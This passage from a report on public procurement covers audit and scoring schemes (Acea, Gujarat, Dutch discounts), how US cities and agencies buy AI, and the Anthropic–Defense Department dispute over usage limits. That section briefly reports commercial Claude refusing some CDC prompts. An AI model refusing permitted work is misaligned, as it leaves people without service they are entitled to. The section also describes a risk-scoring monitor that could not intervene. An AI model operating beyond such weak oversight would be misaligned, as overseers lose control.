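The compliance figures have two weaknesses. No other utility used the same audits, so the researchers could only compare Acea's contractors with their own earlier results. The starting figure of 25% also comes from only about two months of inspections. Still, a rise this large, across nearly every category and all groups of contractors, is hard to attribute to chance.

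By the time Acea applied the new rule, its bidders had similar records. Every bidder in the 34 auctions studied had an index above 76 out of 100. The average was about 88, and the average winner had about 90. Under the formula, that two-point lead was worth less than 1% of the reserve price. The 25% weight had most of its effect before the auctions, because a firm with a poor record would have had to bid a lower price to win.

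### Blackouts, accidents and prices

An index can improve while the service does not, so Andreyanov and colleagues also looked at the power supply. They compared Acea, before and after the announcement, with other electricity distributors that had at least 200,000 customers. Acea's customers had fewer blackouts, and the time they spent in long ones fell by about 43 minutes a year relative to the others. Planned power cuts increased, probably because contractors did more maintenance. Acea had left its water business out of the reform, and leakage there did not improve compared with other water companies.

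The researchers valued the reduction in blackouts at €6.6 million a year, using the Italian regulator's estimates of what an hour without power costs homes and businesses. Acea was the only company in the comparison that had the reform, so any other changes it made around 2007 could account for part of the benefit.

Their estimate for safety, €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, is much less convincing. It relies on an old rule of thumb that one fatal accident occurs for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses. The researchers counted each failed safety item as a lapse on every working day and assumed that a fatal accident would kill all four workers on site. This would mean the reform prevented more than two deaths a year, but their own search of local newspapers found four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years. Better compliance with safety rules very likely reduced accidents, but this calculation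 does not show by how much.

The researchers compared prices in Acea's auctions with those in similar auctions held by other Italian public buyers. Winning discounts rose by about 6 points after the first announcement, as firms competed for contracts on which they could earn a good record, then fell by about the same amount once compliance had levelled off. Over the whole period before the new rule took effect, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Even if the reform caused the entire fall in discounts between the years before it and 2010, an unusually expensive year, it would have cost Acea about €2.2 million a year, a third of the estimated benefit from fewer blackouts.

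Better work cost surprisingly little more. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini 2016), an earlier version of the study, attributes the improvement mainly to reduced moral hazard, meaning that suppliers had been doing less than they promised because nobody made them do more. The 2023 version adds an explanation for the small price increase. When price alone decides, a low-cost, careless firm can bid just below its careful rivals and keep a large margin. The careful firms become stronger competitors when past records also count, so the low-cost firm has to give up some of that margin.

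The researchers tested this by simulating what would have happened if Acea had awarded the same contracts on price alone. The average winner's expected profit would have been about €9,400 per auction, compared with about €8,200 under the new rule, a difference of 12%. Those figures leave out what firms spent on helmets, training and better equipment to raise their scores, so suppliers paid for much of the improvement.

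### Why Acea abandoned the rule

Acea used the new rule for only about 13 months and 36 auctions. Bidders strongly opposed it, understandably, because it hurt their profits. New managers had also replaced the team that designed it, and Acea's staff worried that it was illegal under EU law because it scored the bidder as well as the bid.

Some smaller firms may have lost out as well. Of 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones appeared. But the firms left gradually, with no clear jump at the announcement, and the number of bids per auction stayed at about 11 because the remaining firms bid more often. Contracts became concentrated among fewer winners once the new rule applied, but Acea was also holding fewer auctions by then.

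When Acea went back to awarding contracts on price in June 2011, it kept the audits and gave its inspectors a new power to stop work if they found major violations. The contractor could not resume until it proved that it was fixing them. Compliance stayed high until at least 2017. This complicates the case for scoring past performance, because the power to stop work may have been enough to preserve the gains. Contractors may also have kept good practices they had already invested in. The data don't show how much each explanation contributed, but the power to stop work has a practical advantage, since an inspector can use it the same day, without a court case or a new tender.

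The scheme also depended on conditions that many buyers lack. Acea awarded about 43 of these contracts a year, each lasting a little over a year on average, to a pool of 73 contractors, so a firm that improved its record could hope to benefit soon. A city that buys a housing-benefit assistant once every five years cannot offer that prospect, and a list of 136 items for that product would be out of date by the next tender.

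Buyers could share their records, so that a failure in one city would count in the others. *Should I Share or Should I not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) models this for debarment lists, which are blacklists of contractors that performed badly. Sharing a list increases the punishment, because a listed firm loses access to every agency that uses it. It would also increase the damage from a mistaken entry, so the buyers would need common tests and a way for firms to appeal.

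### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Acea used its own engineers as inspectors. A buyer without such engineers has to rely on outside inspectors, whose honesty depends partly on who hires them. Researchers tested this in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly reports from private environmental auditors. The factories chose and paid the auditors, as American defence contractors do with their assessors under CMMC. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certification for false reports. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

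These rules did not produce honest reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants under the ordinary system paid about $480 on average for an audit. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent technicians who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

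The trial included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
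- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

### What the new audit rules changed

Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors choosing to join the new system cannot explain the result, because many auditors worked under both systems at once and the same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of independent measurements.

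Six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary between plants) lower at plants under the new system than at the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty comparison plants strongly influenced the average, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

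The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit didn't clean up because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator's records show that it issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over.

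Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. One clue is that reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. There is also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old system, presumably because they thought those audits might be rechecked too. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the extra money without doing better audits, and one who faced rechecks but still needed the factory's business would have a reason to be lenient.

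The researchers tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warned that the effect could fade over a longer period if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

A city that asks its supplier to commission an independent test of the AI housing-benefit assistant recreates Gujarat's old system, even if the tester is highly qualified. It would do better to choose the tester itself, pay a fee that covers the work and pay someone else to repeat a sample of the tests. It would also need to act on moderate failures as well as severe ones, or suppliers may fix only the severe ones.

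### Dutch discounts for promised reductions

Two Dutch schemes reward a promise made in the bid and then check whether the winner kept it, whereas Acea rewarded past behaviour and Gujarat policed current behaviour. Both Dutch schemes use a notional discount, which lowers a bid's price for ranking only. If a contractor bids €10 million and earns a 5% notional discount, the buyer ranks the bid as though it were €9.5 million. The contractor can beat a rival who bids €9.6 million and promises nothing, and the buyer still pays it the full €10 million.

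The CO2 Performance Ladder began in 2009 at ProRail, which manages the Dutch railway network, and an independent foundation later took it over. For most of its history it had five levels. A company moves up by measuring its emissions, setting targets to reduce them, publishing the results and working with others in its industry. The higher the level a bidder offers, the larger the notional discount on its price when bids are compared, often about one percentage point per level. An accredited certification body audits the company every year. A winning bidder without the certificate gets time to earn it after the award, and owes a penalty if it fails.

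The ladder mainly assesses how a company manages its emissions, so it resembles the environmental management systems that Swedish buyers required from cleaning firms. Companies set many of their own targets. They also choose and pay their certifier, which was the weak point in Gujarat. A company-wide certificate also fits awkwardly with the EU rule that criteria must relate to the contract, though bidders can reduce that problem by showing that they apply the same practices to the project.

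The environmental cost indicator measures the product instead. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that builds and maintains national roads and waterways, uses it for large construction projects. Each bidder enters its design and materials into standard software, which estimates the environmental damage over the whole life of the road or bridge, including emissions from making the asphalt and concrete. The software converts each type of damage into euros and adds up the amounts. Bids with lower totals earn larger notional discounts.

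Suppose the buyer gives a discount of €2 for every €1 that a design's indicator is below €1 million. A contractor that promises €800,000 earns a discount of €400,000. After construction, it recalculates the indicator from the materials it actually used, and the buyer checks the figures. If the result is €900,000, the contractor deserved a discount of only €200,000. A €200,000 penalty would merely take back the undeserved discount, so Dutch buyers generally set the penalty higher.

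The penalty here would be €300,000, one and a half times the undeserved amount. If the chance of detection were below two-thirds, a contractor that used the whole discount to charge a higher price would still expect to gain from exaggerating. Detection is fairly likely for asphalt, because delivery records list what arrived and from which plant.

The evidence that the Dutch schemes work is much weaker than the evidence for Acea or Gujarat. Evaluations of the ladder have linked it to better energy management and lower emissions among certified companies, but firms chose whether to join, and some would have cut their fuel bills anyway. Research on the indicator is also limited because the indicator measures modelled damage, so a project can do well because its designers chose materials with favourable entries in the database. The Dutch schemes are therefore better evidence that a public buyer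 can run such a system at scale than of how much pollution it prevents.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who measures | What is at stake | When the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acea | The buyer's engineers, at randomly drawn sites | Chance of winning later contracts; after 2011, permission to continue work | Next tender, or the same day |
| Gujarat | Outside auditors whom the plant neither chooses nor pays, with rechecks | The auditor's fee; the plant's risk of closure | After each audit |
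| CO2 Performance Ladder | Certifier that the company pays | Notional discount, then a penalty | At the award and after each yearly audit |
| Environmental cost indicator | The contractor calculates and the buyer checks | Notional discount, then a penalty | At the award and on completion |

Acea and the Gujarat researchers produced the best evidence, and both took the choice of inspector away from the firm being inspected. But the Gujarat approach needed a regulator with the power to shut factories, and Acea's needed a steady flow of contracts. A buyer with neither is closer to the Dutch position, because its main leverage is the money in the current contract. It must then be willing to collect penalties, and Acea's earlier experience with unused penalty clauses suggests that many buyers won't.

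Under the promise-keeping condition from economic theory, the Gujarat trial mainly raised the chance of detection, while the Acea trial mainly raised the cost of a bad result. The Dutch indicator sets the penalty in proportion to the shortfall, whereas the Swedish wage clauses only let buyers terminate the contract.

An indicator calculated on completion works for a road, which stays more or less as the contractor built it. A supplier can change an AI assistant after it passes the final test, so Acea's repeated, unannounced visits are the better model. But Acea's checklist worked because its engineers already knew what a safe worksite looked like and could see most faults on site. Nobody has an equally complete list for benefit decisions, so a supplier that passed every item could still have a faulty system.

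Suppliers resisted in Italy and in Gujarat. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, industry representatives in Gujarat repeatedly asked for extensions and petitioned the court to reconsider the judgment that had created the audit system. They argued, with some justification, that the regulator did nothing with the reports. The court kept the system, and in 2015 the regulator began using software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither officials nor factories choose them.

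No court order backed Acea's rule, and it depended on the managers who had introduced it. Customers benefited from fewer blackouts but had no reason to connect them with a formula for awarding maintenance contracts, while the contractors knew exactly what the formula cost them.

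## How public buyers assess AI suppliers in practice

Some officials who buy AI for American cities don't know what to ask a supplier. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 city employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves. The researchers also read the cities' handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

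The study's cities came from the researchers' own contacts, so the sample leans towards large cities and probably towards officials who already took an interest in AI. The study included no interviews with suppliers or residents. Employees of the smaller cities felt less prepared than the others, so employees in a more typical sample might well feel less prepared too.

### What evaluators could score

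A city procurement specialist, whom the researchers call Liz, showed them the scores from a past IT tender. Ten evaluators had each scored every bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three bidders for a live demonstration. If the criteria in a tender like this don't include harm to residents, an evaluator who is worried about it can't score bidders on it.

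The cities took most of their technical criteria from ordinary software purchases: security, ease of use, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. These criteria suit a payroll program, which buyers can assume will do what its programmers intended. They don't cover whether an AI system can do its job, or whether it will perform worse on the city's residents than on its training data. One participant said the risk of false answers never came up when the city bought a chatbot.

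Older policies affected how officials assessed AI. In cities with established privacy programmes, officials asked suppliers where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Officials in cities without privacy or surveillance rules spoke much more favourably about AI for policing.

The cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems that suppliers kept behind a paywall. Once harms appeared, three employees regretted terms they had negotiated, but cities seldom reopened a contract. One city struggling to reach its supplier discovered it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls.

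Some harms would be hard to foresee in any tender. In a podcast from NASPO (2025), the association of American state procurement officials, the consultant Cari Miller described a local government that fitted its rubbish trucks with AI to detect potholes. The system began reporting homeless encampments as well. Few officials would think to address that in the criteria for a pothole detector, so a buyer also needs some power to change or stop a system after signing the contract.

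### Purchases that never go to tender

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI without a full tender. An employee can buy a subscription with a city purchasing card, use a free service, accept a donation or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. In many cities these acquisitions also skip the checks that come with a tender. A procurement director explained that cities use price thresholds to sort purchases by risk. Price is a tolerable guide to risk for furniture, but one city's generative AI pilot cost $5, and an employee elsewhere used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier.

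A city that buys this way usually accepts the supplier's terms of service unchanged instead of using its own contract template, which includes its minimum security standards and any AI clauses. Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others could not switch off AI features in software they depended on.

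A city could therefore give safety 10 points in the tender for its housing-benefit assistant while caseworkers paste claims into a free chatbot. Three of the seven cities had responded with a separate AI review outside the formal scoring, which can also cover free and cheap tools. This review works best if every purchase passes through one system, but in some cities reviewers could not see which AI tools their colleagues were using.

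Officials reported that most AI bypasses a full tender, but nobody has counted the purchases. State contracts give the claim some support. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) draws on more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by EPIC, a privacy organisation. Over four in five came through NASPO's cooperative programme, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates terms that other states can adopt. These purchases had therefore been through a tender, but states that joined later had little influence over it. Clauses in the lead state's contract, whether weak or strong, carry over to the states that adopt its terms.

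### Suppliers who would not answer

Some suppliers were open about their products. One disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones, which helped a city avoid using them in conditions where they were inaccurate. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of suppliers who refused basic requests for information, often by claiming it was their intellectual property. Cities failed to get accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to learn whether suppliers would train models on city data.

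The reviewer's authority within the city affected whether a purchase went ahead. When a supplier told an IT director called Rebecca that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase. Her city required purchases to pass an AI review, and under its policy that answer was unacceptable. Reviewers in other cities could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Giving the reviewer a veto takes few resources and may well do more than adding questions to the form.

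Public buyers may be unable to interpret the test results suppliers give them, even when the results are accurate. Jennifer, a privacy specialist, said her department asked suppliers for statistics such as R-squared, which measures how well a model's predictions fit the data. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she asked. Suppliers generally tested on their own datasets, so officials could not compare one firm's figure with another's.

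The city employees also disagreed about who should check a system in use. Four of the 19 came from teams that had evaluated systems themselves. One of these teams invented its own measures for a gunshot detector because the supplier had provided neither results nor guidance. Seven employees thought monitoring was the supplier's job. This saves a busy department work, but it relies on the supplier, which has the most to lose from a bad result, to find it.

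### What suppliers write on the AI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José launched in 2023, wrote a standard form, the AI FactSheet, to help officials who don't know what to ask suppliers. It has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and bias. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms and drew on interviews with nine suppliers and ten public officials. Two researchers scored the answers separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then resolved their disagreements.

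Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 earned full marks. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data. One wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

The answers on performance were no better. Twenty-one suppliers reported no results, though 18 of them named a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a figure but did not describe the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No supplier reported results on a public dataset. A city choosing between two AI benefits assistants could not tell from such answers which made fewer mistakes.

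Much of the rest was advertising. One supplier promised to "revolutionize government operations". Another, asked about performance, claimed a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. That would matter to a manager, but it doesn't show how many of the faster reports were wrong.

The suppliers had reasons to write this way. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so a form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. Its reviewers mainly check that forms are complete, not that they are accurate. Suppliers feared that competitors would read anything technical. Many had also built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data that company had used. Some officials didn't want the detail either, and one cared only about how the product solved the problem.

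Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments not to rely on the form for rigorous technical evaluation. They think it is mainly useful for starting a conversation with the supplier. For example, if a supplier writes that people review the system's output for bias, the buyer can ask who reviews it and how often. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from interviews, and the researchers volunteered in the coalition. Nobody has measured whether these conversations lead to better purchases.

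The study covers forms that suppliers filled in voluntarily and mostly for publication. A supplier might disclose more in a confidential bid, particularly if a vague answer could lose it the contract. Kim and Kesari want states to make fact sheets a condition of award and renewal. That would reduce blank answers, but it would not improve vague ones unless officials were willing to reject them. Narrower questions, like those in the accessibility reports, would be harder to answer vaguely.

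### Federal AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) comes closest to an audit of government AI contracts. GAO examined 13 purchases by four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible. It chose the purchases for variety, so the findings do not represent federal buying as a whole.

One of the 13 closely resembles the housing-benefit assistant. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a system called Automated Decision Support to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Department officials said they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. A city with a much smaller staff is unlikely to find this easier.

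Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. They could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one that did not let them require testing after the award. FEMA also bought a tool that assesses damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Staff noticed that it struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart and told the supplier, but did not document the problem. The agency then kept the supplier for another 12 months. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

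None of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, and all four agreed to change this. Acea's scheme relied on counting a supplier's failures against it in the next tender, which a buyer cannot do without such records.

GAO found better practice at Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse images for possible targets. Its early contracts had no AI requirements that officials could hold suppliers to. Officials added more specific requirements to later contracts, and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. A city could run a similar test on a few thousand past benefit claims, if it can afford to pay more than one firm. The Army also turned down a supplier that wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software. But few buyers have the Pentagon's budget or its importance to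 suppliers.

The auditors examined how agencies bought AI, but not whether suppliers had met their safety or oversight terms. The Swedish auditors checked compliance with terms on pay and working hours, but no published audit has done the same for safety or oversight terms in a sample of AI contracts.

Testing may become easier for federal buyers. In March 2026, GSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a joint effort to develop clearer and more consistent ways to test AI systems before agencies use them. FedScoop asked what the scoring rubric would look like and whether GSA would publish the assessments, but got no reply. If the assessments stay private, cities will gain little from them.

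### Breaking "human oversight" into parts

Veterans Affairs had trouble setting criteria partly because there is no agreed list of what to look for. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list for how people and AI systems work together, drawn from research on AI ethics, software requirements and procurement. Its five headings are transparency, human oversight, user competence and workload, accountability, and predictable behaviour when the system changes.

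Under each heading they list what a buyer must define. The table shows the four items under human oversight. The wording and tests in the other two columns are invented examples for the housing-benefit assistant.

| Item to define | Possible requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person must confirm | No refusal takes effect until a caseworker confirms it | Try to issue a refusal without confirmation |
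| Ways to override, suspend or disable the system | A caseworker can reverse any recommendation in two steps | Watch caseworkers reverse sample claims |
| Where uncertain or unusual cases go | Claims with missing income records go to a senior caseworker | Submit claims with the records removed |
| Which roles have which controls | Only the benefits manager can suspend the assistant | Try to suspend it from an ordinary account |

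A buyer can make safety requirements mandatory, award points for how well a supplier meets them, or test them with real users before accepting the system. In one example, a person must be able to override every recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision.

Most of the oversight items are specific enough that two inspectors who tried the system would probably reach the same answer. The items under user competence are much less precise. For example, "constraints on cognitive burden" leaves the city to decide how many claims a caseworker can review properly in a day. The logs are also limited as evidence, because if caseworkers override only one recommendation in a thousand, the assistant may be very accurate or the caseworkers may have stopped reading.

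Abbasi and colleagues leave empirical testing to future work, and there is no published case of a buyer using their list in a tender. The list therefore shows that "human oversight" can be written as checkable items, but not that bidders would respond to them or that officials would run the tests.

### How often AI tenders score safety

Nobody has published figures on how often AI tenders award points for safety or oversight, or how much weight those points carry. The legal commentary *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* predicts that European authorities will favour bids that show a strong understanding of the effects on fundamental rights, but it cites no tenders where this has happened.

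Incomplete data is part of the problem. Sanchez-Graells's *Two policy briefings on digital technologies and procurement* quotes a European Commission statement that only 20% of calls for tenders in the EU are searchable in one place. Purchases made with a city card or a free account leave no tender to search. Researchers could still search the available notices for "human oversight" or "robustness", as Yu and colleagues did for environmental terms.

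The best available figures come from signed contracts. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% as boilerplate, such as force majeure clauses. Transparency terms, including audit rights, made up 5.3%, cybersecurity terms 3.0%, and fairness and accountability terms 2.4%.

The 2.4% amounts to about 90 provisions. Even if no contract had more than one of them, more than half of the 215 contracts had none. Transparency terms averaged slightly less than one per contract. But counting provisions does not distinguish strong audit rights from weak ones, and boilerplate can matter for safety. One official in the city interviews had negotiated an indemnity clause, which Kim and Kesari would class as boilerplate, to settle whether the supplier would pay if someone sued the city over bias.

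Private buyers don't seem to do any better. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific terms were rare in more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023, so a city can't simply borrow the usual commercial terms.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits, and neither did the contract for the replacement system. They argue that such provisions could have exposed the errors before they hurt so many people. The provisions might have helped, but only if someone had carried out the audits, and the Stockholm buyers left similar rights unused.

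### The IEEE procurement standard

In 2025, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published the first international standard for buying AI. IEEE 3119-2025 gives governments common definitions and a process to follow, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, told the National Association of State Procurement Officials that the standard contains six processes and more than 26 tools, and that IEEE offers training in how to apply it.

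The IEEE Standards Association's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that the standard is needed because traditional procurement no longer suits technology with such large social effects. The city interviews support this fairly well. One of the standard's six processes deals only with defining the problem the buyer wants to solve, and following it might have stopped an agency from accepting a chatbot nobody had asked for.

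There is no published account of a government completing a purchase under the standard. Its developers tried to test the draft on real purchases. According to Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, a short summary of an article by the developers, they approached 12 agencies and found two promising partners, an EU agency and a group of British councils. There are no published results from those tests.

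The standard mainly governs what the buyer does, so a city could follow all six processes and still accept a system that makes too many mistakes. The standard would help most in a city that already has people who can judge the evidence these processes produce. Kim and Kesari suggest a cheaper use, with NASPO turning the standard into model clauses that every state could share.

### Can buyers act as regulators?

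The case for governing AI through purchasing starts from the idea that a system can make policy, an argument Kuehnert and colleagues attribute to the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger. If the housing-benefit assistant flags every claim with irregular income, it has in effect created a rule that delays payments to people on casual contracts, and no councillor voted for it. Officials should therefore examine such choices when they buy the system, which they can do only if the supplier is open about them. The law professor David Rubenstein has also argued that governments can use their purchasing to promote ethical AI. A purchase gives them an unusually good opportunity because the supplier wants the contract and they don't need to pass a law first.

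In *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, argues that expecting public buyers to regulate AI through their contracts asks too much of them. He calls for a different approach to regulating "trustworthy" AI in the public sector. He objects that few buyers have the expertise to set standards for AI or check that suppliers meet them. He also objects that the department buying a system is a poor judge of whether it is safe enough, because it wants the savings and has a deadline.

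The evidence on capacity mostly supports Sanchez-Graells. Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria, Jennifer's department could not interpret the answers it received, and most suppliers on the FactSheet gave officials little information. Buyers might do better if they shared experts. Pitt Cyber, a research institute at the University of Pittsburgh, told the federal government that strong federal purchasing guidelines would help states and cities demand more openness from suppliers. But a new president can change federal guidelines. Sanchez-Graells noted in *Some thoughts on the US' Executive Order* that the 2023 executive order on AI called for independent evaluation of suppliers' claims. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

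Buyers' weak position is harder to fix with training. FEMA gave up testing rights to meet a deadline, and city reviewers had no veto, so purchases that failed their standards went ahead. A regulator can keep a product off the market, but when a city refuses one, the supplier loses only that sale. Several employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed were frustrated at having to bargain for basic openness, which they thought should be a condition of any sale.

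Procurement is still needed for decisions that regulation can't easily make. A law can require a benefits system to be accurate, but someone in the city has to decide how many wrong refusals are too many and how many claims one caseworker can check. San José's privacy office is a modest example to follow. It sorts requests by risk, approves low-risk ones without delay and assesses the rest. Kim and Kesari report that the office has no budget line of its own. An ordinary city could do the same, and could refuse any supplier that won't let it test the system on the city's past cases.

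The more ambitious hope is that public buyers can change what AI companies build for all their customers. The best evidence that procurement can have this kind of effect comes from the American recycled-products programme, which had a single measurable requirement. AI buyers have no common measure yet, and many of their purchases are never reviewed by anyone who would apply one.

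## Contract disputes over AI safeguards

Most of the safeguards described so far are buyer-imposed, meaning that a public body wants a limit on a system and has to pay, persuade or force the supplier to accept it. AI developers also impose limits on their customers. For example, a developer's usage policy might forbid a city from refusing anyone housing benefit unless a person has reviewed the claim. This supplier-imposed limit would protect claimants much as the city's own override rule does. But a city short of caseworkers might want to remove the limit, and the developer would have to notice any breach and then act against its own customer.

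The best-documented test of limits imposed by a supplier is the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department. Two federal courts have ruled on it and disagreed.

### Limits that Anthropic could not police

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the commercial version has the usual safety training, filters and usage policy. Instead of filters, the version for national-security customers had only a monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene. Anthropic could not see the scores.

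Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude, so in effect the company depended on the department's good faith or on somebody telling it about a breach.

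The department did not at first treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

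Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months, while both sides argued their case in public. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term, and said that if it refused he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The California court noted that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

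Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that relied on it, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

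Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth's case rested on accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, but Amodei is unelected. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the rules for an operation would depend on which company's software a unit used. Soldiers might also have to wait while the company's lawyers interpreted a phrase such as "mass surveillance". Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called for permission in real time, which would be hard to build into a military plan.

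The department also cited cases in which Claude or Anthropic had raised doubts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, though Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. In a comment to another software vendor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

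Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but objected partly because of Claude's limitations. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on what it knew about its models' failures. The company also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would permit too much. Anthropic offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply decline to buy a model that failed to meet its needs.

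The two principles conflict less than the public argument suggested. A government can decide what is lawful without being entitled to a particular company's product, and a company that turns down work is not deciding what an army does. Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer has special knowledge of how its model fails but not of how far a state should be able to watch its citizens. The objection to a company "veto" is stronger against case-by-case permission than against a fixed prohibition, which a commander can plan around like a vehicle's weight limit.

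### The August ruling in California

On 27 August 2026 the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The court held that this refers to covert acts, not open disagreement about contract terms. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond first.

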